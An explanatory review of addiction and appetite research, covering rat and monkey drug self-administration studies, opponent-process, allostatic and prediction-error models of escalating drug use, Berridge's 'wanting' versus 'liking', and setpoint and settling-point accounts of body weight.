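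The heroin figure comes to only about four animals, and the cocaine deaths are hard to interpret. Cocaine is poisonous in large amounts, and the researchers used a purer form than street dealers sold. It can also suppress appetite directly, so a rat that wastes away on cocaine may be ignoring its hunger or may not feel hungry. Rossi and Stutz could separate these explanations for brain stimulation by replaying the pulses, but the cocaine study had no equivalent control. The healthy heroin rats show that free access to an addictive drug does not by itself make an animal neglect itself.

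*Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an experiment that comes closer to a real trade-off. For eight days, rhesus monkeys chose between cocaine injections and food, with no other source of food. They chose cocaine almost every time and lost 6–10% of their body weight. Appetite suppression may have contributed here too, but the monkeys could have chosen food and increasingly needed it.

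### How a steady target can produce rising intake

Regulation and escalation look like opposites, and the opponent-process theory tries to explain both. The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in the 1970s that a strong feeling sets off a slower reaction in the opposite direction. Manfredi, Liu and Steele (2026), in *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders*, turn the theory into a control system with the equation

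e = a − b

Here a is the immediate effect of the drug, b is the opposing reaction and e is the net state, or how good or bad the animal feels. The a process starts and stops with the drug. The b process starts late, builds up slowly and outlasts the drug, so a first dose brings pleasure followed by a mild low. With repetition b starts sooner, grows larger and lasts longer, which makes the pleasure smaller and the low deeper. If the next dose arrives before b has faded, the remaining b lowers the animal's resting state below where it started.

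Suppose a rat takes cocaine until its net state reaches 10 and then stops. Each unit of cocaine adds 1 to a and leaves behind 0.4 of b. In the first session the rat takes 10 units, which leaves a b of 4. If half of this b remains at the next session, the rat starts at −2 and must take 12 units to reach 10. The table shows how the amounts change if half or four-fifths of b remains from one session to the next.

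| Session | Units taken if half of b remains | Units taken if four-fifths of b remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 25.3 |
| Long run | 16.7 | No limit |

In every session of both columns, the rat stops at the same net state, but the leftover b differs. Each leftover unit makes the rat take one more unit of drug, which creates another 0.4 of b, so one unit becomes 1.4 before any of it fades. If half of that survives to the next session, 0.7 is left and each increase in intake is smaller than the last, whereas if four-fifths survives, 1.12 is left and the increases grow. The intake of a regulator with a fixed target can therefore level off or keep escalating depending only on how much time it has to recover, which would explain why long daily sessions cause escalation more often than short ones. No real rat could follow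 the second column for long, because high doses of cocaine cause convulsions.

Ahmed and Koob (2005), in *Transition to drug addiction*, built a much more detailed model on the same principle. In it, rats regulate the responsiveness of their brain's reward system, using cocaine to move it from its baseline to a target level. When Ahmed and Koob lowered the baseline, the gap widened, and the simulated rats took more cocaine and were more motivated to get it. The model also reproduced the regular spacing of doses within a session.

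Researchers call this an allostatic account, although in the worked example the target stays fixed and only the starting point moves. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* (Levy, Levy and colleagues, 2013) extends Ahmed and Koob's model to people and lets the setpoint deteriorate too. It describes a person who first takes a drug to "feel high" and later takes it to "feel normal".

### Evidence for a sinking baseline

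Researchers can measure b with brain stimulation. They find the weakest current that a rat will work for, called its reward threshold, which rises if the rat's reward system becomes less responsive. Koob (2015), in *The dark side of emotion*, reports that thresholds rose day after day in rats with six-hour cocaine sessions but not in rats with one-hour sessions. In the six-hour rats, the threshold had not returned to normal before the next session began, as the theory requires. The rise also came before the increase in cocaine intake, so heavier use cannot have been the only cause. Koob describes similar results for heroin, methamphetamine and nicotine.

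Koob attributes b partly to weaker reward circuits and partly to more active stress systems. A signalling molecule called corticotropin-releasing factor plays a large role in these stress systems, and drugs that block it reduced the extra intake that came with long access to cocaine, heroin or nicotine. This result and the timing of the thresholds are good evidence that a sinking baseline contributes to escalation.

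It explains relapse less well. Raised thresholds after withdrawal have lasted up to a week, but people often relapse much later. *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence* (Kaplan and Thompson, 2023) attributes late relapse to changes in the stress system that persist during abstinence. The paper also distinguishes a craving for reward, which makes it hard to stop once a person has started, from a craving for relief, which makes it hard to stay abstinent. Only the craving for relief follows directly from a large b.

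The main rival explanation is that drugs increase incentive salience, so the animal wants them more even if it enjoys them less. Koob finds little evidence for this, but Ramborger and colleagues conclude that incentive salience drives escalation and that tolerance does not. They injected rats with a fixed dose of cocaine at three points and filmed how much the rats moved. By the last injection, 22 rats moved less than they had after the first, which the researchers counted as tolerance, and 14 moved more. The two groups self-administered the same amount of cocaine. A better predictor of intake was how much a rat moved around and visited the lever area in the 15 minutes before the lever became available. Rats that showed little of this anticipation early on caught up with the others during long access, in both anticipation and intake.

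This result is evidence against one kind of tolerance but not against b, because a rat can move as much as ever while its reward threshold rises. Both processes could be at work. Another possibility, from A. David Redish's learning model, is that the drug keeps raising its own learned value.

### Giving rats something else to choose

Most of the rats in these experiments lived in bare cages where the drug lever was the only thing of interest. Lenoir and colleagues also offered theirs a lever that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each rat had twelve trials a day, ten minutes apart. In the first four, it had one lever at a time so that it could sample both rewards. In the last eight, it had to choose between the saccharin and an injection of cocaine. Across the study's experiments, 94% of the rats preferred the saccharin. Rats that had never tried either reward developed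 this preference by the second day.

Lenoir and colleagues then tested most of the obvious objections. The rats preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst alone did not explain their choice of saccharin. They still chose saccharin when the cocaine dose was six times stronger, close to the dose that causes convulsions, so the cocaine had not been too weak. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds weakened the preference but did not reverse it. Rats that had just spent an hour injecting cocaine also switched to saccharin as soon as they could choose. The 11 rats that had escalated their intake to 26 milligrams a day switched as well, and after ten days none of them preferred cocaine.

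One objection was that the ten-minute gaps prevented the rats from reaching the drug level they would have chosen, which might have made cocaine less attractive. Ahmed describes a later version in which rats started each trial themselves. They still chose sweet water almost every time. When they had drunk enough, they often paused for more than five minutes without taking cocaine, although the same rats took about ten doses an hour when cocaine was the only option.

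The experiments show that cocaine has a limited value to most rats, even after heavy use. They don't show that a homeostatic drive limits drug-taking, because the rats were not hungry and saccharin has no calories, so the rats that chose it over cocaine were not meeting a bodily need.

Of the 184 rats that Ahmed's laboratory tested over five years, 16 (8.7%) preferred cocaine, and heavier past use did not clearly raise that share. Ahmed regards these rats as the best candidates for truly compulsive users, partly because they kept choosing cocaine over sugar when they were hungry. That evidence is limited because the hunger test in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* included only three cocaine-preferring rats.

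The majority's preference also depends on how much work each reward takes. In *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (Nowak, Estes and colleagues, 2025), cocaine took three lever presses throughout a session, while the number needed for a sugar pellet rose from one to 50. Rats mostly took sugar in the early trials and cocaine in the later ones. They also took more cocaine when the dose rose from 0.2 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, but a further increase to 0.8 made no clear difference. No group was offered a salt solution in place of cocaine, so some of the late switching may have been frustration with the sugar lever.

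Nowak and colleagues then tested the rats after a day without food. The rats took more sugar and chose cocaine less often, though the drop in cocaine choices was just short of statistical significance. When a ten-second burst of loud noise followed each cocaine choice, they chose cocaine less often and sugar more often. The shift to sugar came mainly from the males. Females that gave up some cocaine tended to skip trials instead of taking the sugar. The noise experiment used seven rats of each sex, so this difference needs to be replicated before it is relied on.

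Company can draw rats away from cocaine even better than sugar does. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a 2021 study by Venniro and colleagues in which rats could press one lever for cocaine or another for access to a fellow rat. All the rats chose the other rat every time, unless the meeting came after a long delay or with a punishment. The procedure may favour this result because, according to *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*, rats in the original version lived in pairs before the experiment, so they may have missed company.

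The monkeys that chose cocaine over food show how much the outcome depends on the species, the dose and the alternative. People dependent on cocaine often choose it over money in the laboratory, but their choices also depend on the conditions. Nowak and colleagues cite studies in which these users mostly took the money when the cocaine dose was low, mixed their choices at moderate doses and mostly took cocaine at high doses. They also chose more cocaine when the money required more work.

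### How many people become addicted, and how many stop

Most people who try an addictive drug don't become addicted to it. In a national survey of Americans, Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) found that the share of users who had ever become dependent was about 32% for tobacco, 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 9% for cannabis. Ahmed points out that such figures depend partly on how popular and available a drug is. When a drug is out of fashion, the people who still take it up may be unusually vulnerable, and many people never have enough access to a drug to learn how they would react.

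Most people who do become dependent eventually stop meeting the criteria. Using a later and larger American survey, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated the lifetime chance of remission at 84% for nicotine, 91% for alcohol, 97% for cannabis and 99% for cocaine. Half of the people with cocaine dependence had remitted within about five years, but this took about 14 years for alcohol and about 26 for nicotine. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the survey misses people who have died and many who are in prison. Remission also doesn't require abstinence, and it can end in relapse.

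Much of this recovery happens without treatment. Dawson and colleagues (2005) studied 4,422 Americans who had been dependent on alcohol at some time before the previous year. Only a quarter were still dependent, and only about a quarter had ever received treatment. Even if every treated person had stopped being dependent, at least two-thirds of those who were no longer dependent had never been treated. Some of those who were no longer dependent still had a few symptoms, so they had not fully recovered.

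The best-known case is the American soldiers who became addicted to heroin and other opiates in Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins followed them after they came home and found that only 5% relapsed within ten months, and 12% within three years. Coming home removed the supply, the cues and much of the stress at once, so the study can't show which mattered most. It does show that a period of heavy opiate use need not create a permanent need for the drug.

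### Brain disease or choice

Koob defines addiction as a chronic, relapsing disorder that involves compulsive drug-taking, loss of control over intake and a bad emotional state when the drug is unavailable. The case for calling it a brain disease rests on physical changes that fit these symptoms. Brain scans show that people with addiction have fewer of one type of dopamine receptor and less activity in frontal regions involved in judging rewards. Many also say that they want to stop and can't, which is hard to explain if they are doing what they prefer.

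Ahmed notes that scans of people leave it largely unsettled whether these changes cause addiction, and that the changes are not distinctive enough to diagnose it. Animal studies provide better evidence of causation, since reward thresholds rise before intake does. But a change can make a drug more attractive without taking away the ability to refuse it. The rats that tripled their cocaine intake had presumably undergone many of these changes, yet they soon gave up the drug for sweet water.

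The psychologist Gene Heyman defends the opposing view in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009). He argues that people can slide into addiction without an irresistible urge, through a series of ordinary choices that each look best at the time. Suppose a drug is worth 10 today and the alternative is worth 8, and each day of use lowers both values by 1. Someone who compares only today's options will always take the drug. After five days the drug is worth 5 and the alternative 3, so the person is worse off than someone who took the alternative from the start and still gets 8. The brain changes that Koob describes are compatible with this account, because a growing b could cause the falling values.

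Addicted people respond to better alternatives, as the choice view predicts. Contingency management programmes reward people, often with small prizes, for drug tests that show abstinence. Nowak and colleagues describe marked benefits for people addicted to stimulants. The United States has no approved medication for stimulant addiction, though researchers are now trying appetite-reducing drugs against several addictions. Recovery without treatment also supports the choice view. However, people who recover unaided may have had milder addictions, so their recovery is weak evidence about the most severe cases.

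Ahmed discusses the view that a person who takes a drug to avoid withdrawal sickness is making a rational decision and is not yet a compulsive user. Similarly, a newborn whose mother used heroin can be physically dependent on it without being addicted. If this view is right, a sinking baseline gives people a strong reason to keep taking a drug, but does not by itself explain why they do so against their own judgement.

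Much of the dispute depends on what "loss of control" means. For most addicted people and nearly all rats, the evidence rules out loss of control in the sense that no alternative or penalty can change their behaviour. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that people need unusually large or immediate incentives to give up something they already wish to give up, and a defender of the choice view could accept that claim too.

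### The share of users who meet each test

Drug use meets the escalation test more often than any other. About 70% of rats escalate their intake when they have access to cocaine for six hours a day, compared with about 12% when they have access for one hour. Intake in Ramborger and colleagues' rats was still increasing in the third week, so nobody knows where the rise would end. There is no comparable percentage for people because surveys record diagnoses rather than doses.

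The share of animals or people that put a drug ahead of vital needs depends on the conditions. The monkeys did so for eight days, and most rats with unlimited cocaine wasted away, whether or not they still felt hungry. When rats had a sweet alternative, about 9% preferred cocaine, and only a few of those were hungry when they chose. For people, the dependence figures of 17% for cocaine and 23% for heroin are a rough upper limit on this share, because a person can be diagnosed as dependent without giving up food, sleep or safety.

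Cocaine fails the no-satiation test in ordinary self-administration because rats wait after each dose, even if for less time once their intake has escalated. The evidence also counts against the idea that no amount is enough, at least at any given moment. Rats take larger doses less often, and most still chose saccharin over cocaine when the cocaine dose was made six times stronger.

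## How learning can raise the value of a reward without limit

A rat that waits for its cocaine level to fall before pressing the lever again limits how much it takes at a time, but the drug can still become more valuable to it with every dose. How much an animal values a reward depends partly on learning. Learning normally has its own limit, which some theorists think drugs can weaken or remove.

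### Why learning normally stops

A prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In the simplest theory of reward learning, each error moves the animal's estimate of a reward's value by a fixed fraction:

error = reward − expected value

new value = old value + learning rate × error

Suppose a food pellet is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first pellet is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 and the value rises to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises the value to 0.19. The value is about 0.65 after 10 pellets and about 0.995 after 50. It never passes 1, because a pellet that the animal fully expects produces no error. This limit doesn't depend on satiation. Even a rat whose food drained out of its stomach, so that it never felt full, would stop raising its estimate of the pellet.

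*The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the same pattern in dopamine neurons. They fire when a reward arrives unexpectedly. As the animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, they fire more at the cue and less at the reward.

### A dopamine surge that expectation cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine by its chemical action, whether or not the animal expected the drug. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addiction on this fact. In the model, a drug provides an ordinary reward, which the animal can learn to expect, and a dopamine surge D, which expectation cannot cancel. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the error becomes:

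error = the larger of (reward − expected value + D) and D

The error can therefore never fall below D. Redish's simulations used a reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. With the same learning rate of 0.1 as before, the first dose produces an error of 1.025 and raises the value to about 0.10. The value passes 1 at the 36th dose. A food pellet would produce no further learning at that point, but each further dose of the drug adds 0.1 × 0.025, or 0.0025. Another 400 doses bring the value to 2, and 400 more bring it to 3.

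The value grows without limit because the error cannot fall below a floor, not because of the extra dopamine alone. If D were simply added to the reward, the value would settle at 1.025, as it would for a slightly better pellet.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that real values grow forever. Because the brain adapts to cocaine in ways that probably limit its effect, Redish also tried a version of the model in which the effect of dopamine shrinks by 1% with each dose. The additions of 0.0025 then shrink too, halving after 69 doses, and they total at most 0.0025 ÷ 0.01, or 0.25, however many doses the animal takes. The simulated agents behaved much as before, so the behaviour Redish wanted to explain does not require a value without limit.

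An animal may still choose something else over a drug whose value can grow without limit. In the simulations, a large enough alternative drew agents away from the drug, but agents with more experience of it needed a larger one. Redish therefore suggested that vouchers for staying off drugs should work best early in an addiction. When rewards became harder to get, agents' choice of natural rewards also fell nearly twice as steeply as their choice of drugs.

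Some of the animal evidence fits the model poorly. In Ahmed's laboratory, heavier past use did not clearly raise the share of rats that preferred cocaine to sweet water. Pascoli and colleagues ran a closer test of the model, in which they tested mice for a month and used light to drive their dopamine neurons directly. The mice's preference for the light did not grow over more than 500 trials. With the numbers above, the light's value would have risen from 1 to more than 1.6 even if a mouse had chosen it in only half of those trials. The true learning rate could be much lower, but then the growth would take much longer to matter.

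### Do drugs escape blocking?

The model's most distinctive prediction concerns blocking, a standard finding about learning from two cues. A rat first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, leaving no error to learn from. If the reward is a drug instead of food, and the drug always produces an error of at least D, the rat should learn about the light even though the tone already predicts the drug.

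Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007, in an experiment that Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) describe in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*. One group of rats took cocaine accompanied by a tone, and another took it without a signal. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. The light became rewarding only to the rats that had no earlier experience of the tone. In the other rats, the tone blocked learning about the light, as it would have with food.

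A study of nicotine was somewhat more favourable to Redish. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. For ten days, some rats in each group received the reward together with a first cue, while the others received the cue at unrelated times. Over the next four days, every rat received the reward with a second cue. The rats could then press a lever that switched on the second cue or another that did nothing. Among the food rats, those whose first cue had not predicted the food made 69% of their presses on the working lever, compared with 59% for the others, so learning about the first cue had partly blocked learning about the second. The corresponding figures for the nicotine rats were 55% and 57%, which showed no blocking.

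However, 55% is not reliably better than chance. The nicotine rats learned so little about the second cue, even when no previously trained cue could interfere, that there was hardly any learning to block. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant. Jaffe and colleagues put more weight on the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue, which also pressed a good deal for the second. This is weak evidence because the group was small and selected after the fact.

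The two drugs plausibly differ because they affect dopamine neurons in different ways. Nicotine makes the neurons fire in more bursts, and bursts are thought to carry the error signal. Cocaine keeps released dopamine active for longer but tends to reduce the firing itself. If this explanation is right, the model can still apply to nicotine but not to cocaine, the drug on which Redish based it.

Better support for the mechanism comes from rats that received no drug. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues taught nine rats that two lights predicted two kinds of food, then added a new sound to each light. As one of the foods arrived, the researchers used light pulses to make the rats' dopamine neurons fire 20 times a second, close to the natural rate after a surprise. The rats later spent more time at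 the food port during the sound that had been paired with the stimulation. The extra dopamine at the moment of an expected reward had evidently overcome blocking.

But the same study shows that a dopamine signal can teach a rat that one thing follows another without making either of them more valuable. When stimulation at 20 pulses a second was itself the reward, another group of rats would press once to get it but largely gave up when it took five or ten presses. A sound that predicted the stimulation did not spur them to press either. At 50 pulses a second, faster than these neurons normally fire, rats worked about as hard for the stimulation as for sugar pellets. Redish's model uses the whole error to update value. If part of the error goes into other kinds of learning, value will grow more slowly than the equation implies.

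### A revised model with a rising baseline

Dezfouli and colleagues revised the model because of the cocaine result, and also because Redish's version left ordinary rewards untouched. People with long cocaine habits respond less to money and other rewards. In the revised model, the brain measures each reward against a baseline:

error = the larger of (reward − expected value + D) and D, minus the baseline

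The baseline is the average of recent rewards plus an amount that rises slightly with each dose of the drug, towards a ceiling, and falls slightly with each natural reward. Once the baseline reaches D, the error can fall to zero or below, so learning can stop. In simulations of about 2,000 doses, the drug's value rose, levelled off and then fell. A known cue also blocked learning about a new one, as it had in the rats.

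After long use, even the revised agents took the drug despite a shock before each dose, though the shock had deterred them early in training. The same shock always deterred them from seeking a natural reward. Taking a drug despite a severe penalty is therefore not evidence that its value is unlimited, since the drug's value in this model stays finite. The model also makes experienced agents more impatient. Their high baseline means they lose more by waiting, so they favour a small reward now over a large one later.

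Dezfouli and colleagues took the rising baseline from Ahmed and Koob's work on reward thresholds. In the allostatic account of escalation, that rise leads the animal to take more, whereas in the revised learning model it stops the drug's value from growing. The two effects are compatible, since an animal could need more of a drug to feel normal while no longer learning to value each dose more highly.

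The equation implausibly predicts that if the shock comes after the drug instead of before it, no shock is severe enough to put the agent off, because the floor keeps the shock from affecting learning. Dezfouli and colleagues themselves call this prediction questionable and suggest a softer rule. Their model also has no variable for dose and no short-term satiety, so it cannot reproduce the regular intervals between a rat's injections.

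Manu's *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) similarly criticizes this whole family of models. If a larger dose is a larger reward, a rat should press more for it, but rats instead wait longer between doses. Manu adds that people plan their drug use, that many recover without treatment, and that mice without dopamine can still come to prefer cocaine. Another problem is that craving can grow during abstinence. In a 2001 experiment by Grimm and colleagues, rats sought cocaine more intensely the longer they went without it. Redish's model can't explain this increase, because in it only a dose can raise the drug's value.

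Some of these objections are stronger than others. Redish acknowledged that the model left out the regulation of drug levels, and asked readers to judge the model by its predictions. The objection about recovery is also slightly too strong, because in ordinary prediction-error learning, an expected reward that fails to arrive produces a negative error and lowers the value. This applies to an animal that keeps pressing a lever that no longer delivers a reward, but it does little to explain recovery in a person who decides to stop. Redish also conceded that such models account poorly for the loss of a reward, especially for how easily old habits return.

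### "Wanting" without "liking"

Pursuit can also grow through incentive salience, the pull towards a reward or its cue. Berridge writes "wanting", in quotation marks, for this pull and "liking" for the pleasure the reward gives. In the 1980s Berridge, like most neuroscientists, believed that dopamine produced pleasure, and tried to confirm this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones, so their expressions measure "liking" independently of how much they eat.

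Drugs that blocked dopamine did not reduce the rats' pleasure reactions to sugar. After the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the rats' brains, the rats still showed normal signs of pleasure at a sweet taste but no longer tried to eat. Electrical stimulation that released dopamine made rats eat eagerly without increasing their signs of pleasure. Opioids and some related chemicals doubled or tripled these "liking" reactions when they acted on spots in the brain about a cubic millimetre in size, but dopamine in the same spots never increased them.

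Later studies of people had similar results. Dopamine blockers reduced how much people said they wanted more of a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, did not make ordinary people report more pleasure.

Berridge and Terry Robinson, a colleague at Michigan, built a theory of addiction on this separation. Repeated heavy drug use can sensitise the dopamine system, so that it reacts more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. Tolerance may reduce the pleasure at the same time. Sensitisation can last for years, and it grows over weeks of abstinence, which would account for the rats whose craving increased without any drug. Falling pleasure is usually one reason to stop, as when a thirsty person enjoys each mouthful less and slows down, but it would do little to slow drug use that isn't driven by pleasure.

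Some people with Parkinson's disease take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, and 15% or more of these patients develop compulsions such as gambling, shopping or sex. They do not seem to enjoy the activities more than before. The compulsions usually weaken when the doctor lowers the dose or stops the drug, so this kind of "wanting" depends heavily on the current state of the dopamine system, not only on a value the patient has learned.

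"Wanting" also comes and goes with cues. When researchers injected amphetamine into a rat's nucleus accumbens, a part of the forebrain that receives much of the brain's dopamine, the rat's dopamine stayed high for an hour, but it did not work for its reward the whole time. A sound associated with the reward set off a much larger burst of effort than usual, which faded within about a minute of the sound ending. Sensitisation can therefore make these bursts stronger and longer over the years, but nothing in these experiments suggests that sensitisation grows forever.

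### Brain stimulation as seeking without satisfaction

If dopamine does not produce pleasure, rats that press a lever thousands of times an hour for brain stimulation may not be enjoying it much, although Olds took the pressing as a sign of pleasure. When experimenters in the 1960s switched on the same electrodes without making the rats press a lever, the rats began to eat, drink, mate or care for young. Berridge explains both the pressing and these urges as an increase in "wanting". The pulse makes the lever and whatever else is nearby more attractive, and because it doesn't satisfy the rat, the rat is ready to press again after each press.

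Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022), in *Seeking motivation and reward*, reach a similar view from how stimulated animals move. Stimulation that rats will work for also makes them run forward, sniff and explore, and makes them work harder for other rewards. Kesner and colleagues call the state behind this behavior seeking motivation. They also distinguish brain stimulation and addictive drugs from food and water, because no known homeostatic mechanism regulates the desire for stimulation or drugs.

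Berridge describes two patients who behaved much as this account suggests. When doctors first switched on an electrode in one woman's brain, she talked so much that nobody could interrupt her. With further stimulation, according to the published case report, she was in love with two neurologists and tried to embrace and kiss people. When doctors in Cologne switched on a man's electrode, he said that he had never visited the city's cathedral and meant to go soon. He went the day after the operation.

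The evidence that stimulation doesn't cause pleasure is less complete than the evidence that it causes "wanting". The facial tests showed that stimulation does not make sugar taste better to a rat, but they could not determine whether the stimulation itself feels good, because rats have no known facial expression for that kind of pleasure.

### Rats that suddenly want salt

An experiment with salt shows that an animal can "want" something its past experience has taught it to dislike, although Redish suggested that incentive salience corresponds to learned value. Rats learned that whenever a metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would squirt water as salty as the Dead Sea into their mouths. The taste disgusted them, and they came to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies lose sodium overnight and to imitate the hormones of salt deficiency, a condition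 none of the rats had experienced before. When the lever next appeared, before the rats had tasted the salt in their new state, they jumped on it and licked and nibbled it as if it signalled sugar.

Simple prediction-error learning cannot explain this. The lever's stored value was negative, and only a mouthful that was better than expected could have raised it. Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward explains the behavior if the brain remembers what the lever brings and recalculates the value of that outcome from the body's current needs. A mouthful is a punishment when it pushes a well-supplied rat past its sodium setpoint, but a reward when the rat is depleted.

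Berridge argues that the cue was essential and that the deficit alone would have had much less effect. People who develop a salt deficiency for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill but don't crave salt until they come across some and find they want handfuls of it.

"Wanting" for drugs also depends on bodily state, but the states that strengthen it include stress, excitement and the drug's own effect. A dose of a drug can temporarily make a sensitised person want more, whereas eating salt removes the deficit that made salt attractive.

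Even for food, the body does not fully control "wanting". If a cue has accompanied food that rats ate while hungry, it can later make them eat when they are no longer hungry. A reminder of hunger alone is not enough to make them eat, since rats do not eat more when they return to a place where they were often hungry.

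## Eating past energy balance

A full animal that eats in response to a cue usually makes up for it by eating less afterwards, and it gains fat only if it doesn't. Researchers understand the controls on hunger better than those on any other drive discussed so far, so hunger is a good test of whether a regulated drive can reliably keep pursuit within bounds.

### How the body restrains eating

Adults often gain about 10 kilograms over midlife while eating many tons of food. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* puts the mismatch between energy eaten and energy used at about 0.2%. It also describes more direct evidence of regulation. Rats eat more when experimenters dilute their food or raise their metabolic rate, and so keep their normal weight. Animals that receive extra calories through a stomach tube eat less on their own, and stop eating altogether if the extra is large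 enough. After the tube feeding ends, they keep undereating until they return to their original weight. Two rhesus monkeys responded to prolonged overfeeding by eating nothing for up to 35 days.

Signals from the gut end individual meals, but the body must also keep track of its fat over weeks and months. According to *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control*, Kennedy proposed in the early 1950s that fat sends a signal to the brain, and that the brain compares this signal with a target. The discovery of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, strongly supported this idea. When fat stores shrink, leptin falls, and AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus become more active and drive the animal to eat.

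A few people are born unable to make leptin. They are intensely hungry from infancy, even when they have plenty of stored energy, and become severely obese. Leptin injections reduce their appetite and weight. Like the rats whose food drained out of the stomach, they overeat because a stop signal is missing.

Ordinary obesity is different, because most people with it produce a lot of leptin. The usual explanation is that their brains have become resistant to it, but *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control* cites several studies that question whether leptin resistance exists. When researchers infused leptin into mice, the results suggested that high leptin is unlikely to be what keeps weight at an obese level.

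### Changing only the food

An animal with all its signals intact can still become obese if the food is attractive enough. In 1976 Anthony Sclafani and Deleri Springer gave adult rats supermarket foods such as cookies, salami, cheese and peanut butter alongside their usual chow. Over two months, without force-feeding or any interference with their brains, these rats gained far more weight than rats that had only chow.

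The best-known human experiment is a trial that Kevin Hall and colleagues published in 2019. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later reanalysis of the data, summarises the design. Ten men and ten women, with an average age of 31 and stable weight, lived in a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They ate ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) and unprocessed food for two weeks each, in random order. The menus matched in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Each contained about twice the energy a person needed, so the participants decided how much to eat. The researchers weighed every food before and after each meal.

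People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained about 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost a similar amount on the other. The restraint on eating therefore failed within days in adults whose weight had been steady.

The trial is weaker evidence about what caused the overeating. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* points out that the two menus contained very different dishes, such as ravioli on one and baked cod on the other, so people may have liked one menu better. The trial also had no break between the diets. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* adds that ultra-processed products supplied 81% of the energy on one diet and none on the other, a contrast that no real population shows. A Japanese trial found a larger gap of 814 kilocalories a day, but it had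 only nine participants, who spent a week on each diet and knew which one they were eating. Their unprocessed diet also contained much more fibre.

Two trials from 2025 narrow the claim. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* gave 55 overweight or obese adults in England two eight-week diets, both designed to follow the national dietary guidelines. Participants could eat as much as they liked, and they lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. Most of their energy had come from ultra-processed products before the trial, so changing which products they ate was apparently enough to start a modest loss. Processing still made a difference, but the trial shows that a diet of ultra-processed food does not always cause weight gain.

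The other trial, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, compared two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed. Participants spent two weeks eating foods that people eat quickly and two weeks eating foods that take longer to eat. Eating rate affected how much they ate throughout the trial, which suggests that texture accounts for part of the effect that people attribute to processing. Someone who eats soft food quickly can swallow many calories before signals from the gut arrive.

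### Why weight gain levels off

None of these trials lasted long enough to show where a gain would end. Simple arithmetic shows why it should end somewhere, even in a person whose appetite takes no notice of body fat. A heavier body uses more energy. Suppose each extra kilogram raises daily energy use by 25 kilocalories and takes 7,700 kilocalories to build. Someone who starts eating 500 kilocalories a day more than before will gain about 0.9 kilograms in the first two weeks and 14 kilograms in the first year. But the surplus shrinks as weight rises:

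final gain = extra intake ÷ extra energy use per kilogram = 500 ÷ 25 = 20 kilograms

After a gain of 20 kilograms, the heavier body burns all of the extra food and weight stops rising. If appetite also grows by 15 kilocalories for each kilogram gained, the final gain rises to 500 ÷ (25 − 15), or 50 kilograms. Weight rises without limit only if intake grows at least as fast as energy use.

This is the settling-point account of body weight. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* describes the settling point as the weight that results from diet, lifestyle and a person's constitution, with little active regulation. It compares the rival setpoint account to a car's cruise control. A fixed setpoint still allows some weight gain on tasty food, as in the earlier example of a creature that gets a bonus for every bite. The setpoint may also shift upwards after long overeating, according to evidence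 described in *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity*.

In John Speakman's account, the body acts against weight loss below a lower limit and against weight gain above an upper one. Between the two, weight depends on food and habits. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* gives the evolutionary reasoning. Being too thin risks starvation and being too heavy makes an animal slow, but anything in between has little effect on survival. Predators have posed little threat to human ancestors for about two million years, thanks to fire, weapons and cooperation, so moderate fatness may have done them little harm. Nobody knows how the body would enforce the upper limit.

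The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when a person or animal gains weight on a rich diet and then returns to its earlier diet.

| Account | What stops the gain | What happens when the old diet returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setpoint | Appetite falls as weight rises above the target | The animal eats less than usual until it reaches its old weight |
| Setpoint that has moved up | Appetite falls near the new target | Hunger rises as weight falls, and the animal tends to stay heavy or regain |
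| Settling point | The heavier body uses more energy | Weight drifts back to its old level, with no special change in hunger |
| Two limits | Higher energy use within the zone, lower appetite at the upper limit | Weight follows the diet within the zone, and appetite stays low only above the upper limit |

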